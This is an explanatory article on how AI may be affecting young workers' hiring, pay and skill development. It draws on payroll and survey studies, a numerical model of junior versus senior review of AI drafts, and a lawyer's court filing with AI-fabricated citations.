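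Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The researchers calculated this gap for two sets of firms, which differ in how far back their records go.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
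|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half in one set of firms and by more than two-thirds in the other. None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Young graduates may have had trouble finding work for a reason other than AI, such as firms hiring too many of them during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge both possibilities.

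They also found that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, reports that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The 16 percent figure is one of these estimates, so it is less secure than it seemed in 2025. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

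*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in national survey data for June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment rate also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. Counting people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

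These results can be consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a store is employed but isn't counted among young programmers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. A low unemployment rate is therefore limited reassurance for someone whose chosen career has fewer openings.

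#### Pay and early experience

Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower junior engineers' pay and possibly increase their employment, as navigation software did for taxi drivers. But in the payroll data, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell and their base pay changed little. Employers may be slow to cut salaries, or they may see juniors' work as the simple part of the profession's work. In the second case, automating that work raises the standard for entry, as it did for accounting clerks.

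Other evidence on pay suggests a few years of experience have become more valuable. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (*Practice Makes Perfect*, 2026) compared US earnings in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with earnings in the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release. They argue that AI supplies knowledge people can write down and teach, which makes schooling less scarce but may make judgment learned through practice more valuable.

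Before the release, an extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.5 percent in exposed occupations. Afterward, that gain fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to less exposed occupations. The value of an extra year of experience rose by about 0.26 points for someone three years out of school and fell by about 0.12 points for someone 25 years out. Perhaps some of what older workers know is tied to methods that AI has replaced.

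By the researchers' fitted formula, these changes add up to about 1.8 percent over the first seven years of work, so the pay gap between a newcomer and someone with seven years' experience has widened slightly in exposed jobs. This fits the idea that employers value experience more, but it doesn't show whether experienced workers have become more skilled. The figures also leave out people without jobs, including anyone who failed to get hired.

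### Falling hiring and failing to learn

Hiring fewer juniors and teaching them less are separate effects. A firm that hires five juniors instead of ten, but trains them as well as ever, has cut junior jobs without creating a learning problem. If it still hires ten but lets AI do so much of their work that they learn little, the problem will not appear in any employment figures.

The payroll data don't measure skill, and everyone in the patent experiment already had a job. The fall in young people's employment is therefore not evidence for Autor's claim about skill, and a recovery in hiring would not be evidence against it.

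Employers might hire fewer juniors if they found that juniors were learning little, but they would take years to notice, and the employment gap began to open soon after 2022. Firms more likely hired fewer juniors because AI could do some of their work, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Hiring fewer juniors could also improve the training each one gets, if senior lawyers spent the same total time teaching.

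### Whether unaided skill keeps its value

Autor's warning matters for careers only if employers still need people who can work without AI, and they may not. Hardly anyone worries that accountants have become worse at long division, because calculators are reliable and always available. If AI becomes equally reliable at drafting patents, a junior who never learns to do it alone may lose nothing of value.

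Patent drafting may already be moving in this direction. In a Law360 report, current and former Google and Meta lawyers said that AI's drafts often win blind tests and that AI is rapidly getting better at drafting. Both companies develop AI, so these lawyers may be more enthusiastic than most. But a blind test compares drafts fairly, and the result is hard to dismiss if it comes up often.

Some forecasters think AI could soon overtake experts in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, depicts AI systems that far surpass human experts by the end of 2027. A lawyer who starts practicing in 2026 will have seven years of experience in 2033. Even if the scenario came true a few years late, AI would surpass the best patent lawyers before then.

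Autor and Thompson expect slower change and are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. They also take seriously the possibility that human labor will lose its scarcity value altogether. In chess, a person and a computer together played better than either alone for a time, until computers improved so much that the person no longer helped.

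How much a person's checking helps depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well they check. Suppose a junior reviewer corrects 60 percent of the AI's faulty claims but introduces errors into 2 percent of its sound ones, while a senior reviewer corrects 90 percent and introduces errors into 0.5 percent. The table shows how many of 1,000 claims would be faulty after review.

| Faulty claims in the AI's draft | After a junior's review | After a senior's review |
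|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 15 |
| 10 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 |

When the AI makes 100 mistakes, both the junior and the senior reviewer improve the draft. When it makes 10, the junior does more harm than good, but the senior still helps. When it makes only one, the client is better off if neither changes the draft. As AI improves, modest skill therefore loses its value before exceptional skill does. Similarly, in Autor and Thompson's model, automation raises experts' wages until it reaches the tasks that require their expertise.

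The blind tests can't show which row of the table describes patent drafting today. An attorney can prefer an AI's draft to a human's even if the AI's contains a serious mistake, and a good lawyer's corrections may still improve the winning draft. Some mistakes also take years to appear, as "permanently attached" might in the travel mug claim.

The case of Brian Mitchell, a San Francisco attorney, shows what can happen when nobody catches AI's mistakes. He represented Magpul Industries, which makes firearms accessories, in a dispute over two ammunition magazine patents. He prepared a chart for the court explaining what 10 terms in the patents meant. By Law360's count, the chart had 48 citations to the patents' descriptions and the record of their examination. Kass (2025), in *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, reported that Mitchell admitted AI had fabricated nearly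 all of the chart, and that he was effectively off the case.

According to Kline (2026), one AI tool drafted the proposed definitions in *In re Mitchell* and Mitchell used a second to check them, but wrong citations still reached the court. An extra AI review therefore doesn't guarantee correct citations, and the lawyer remains responsible for what it misses.

The case is weaker evidence that lawyers need to be able to draft without AI. A law student could have found the false citations by opening the patents, and so could a program with access to the documents. Mitchell's chart dates from spring 2025 or earlier, and AI tools have improved a lot since. Judging whether a claim is too narrow is a better example of a check that takes expertise, because there is no document to compare the claim with.

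A junior lawyer has to decide how much to practice without AI, though nobody knows how long the expertise this builds will be valuable. An hour a day of unaided drafting takes little time relative to the length of a career. If AI soon surpasses every expert, that time will be wasted, but being quick with today's tools probably won't be worth much either. If AI doesn't surpass them soon, the junior will have a skill that fewer people are learning.

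AI could make training young workers a bad investment for firms. Suppose a law firm would spend $360,000 training a lawyer and expects to earn back $600,000. If there is an even chance that AI will make the lawyer's expertise worthless before the firm earns any of that back, the expected return is only $300,000. That is less than the training costs, so the firm is better off not training anyone. If many firms reason this way and AI then improves more slowly than they expected, experienced lawyers will be scarce and expensive in the 2030s.
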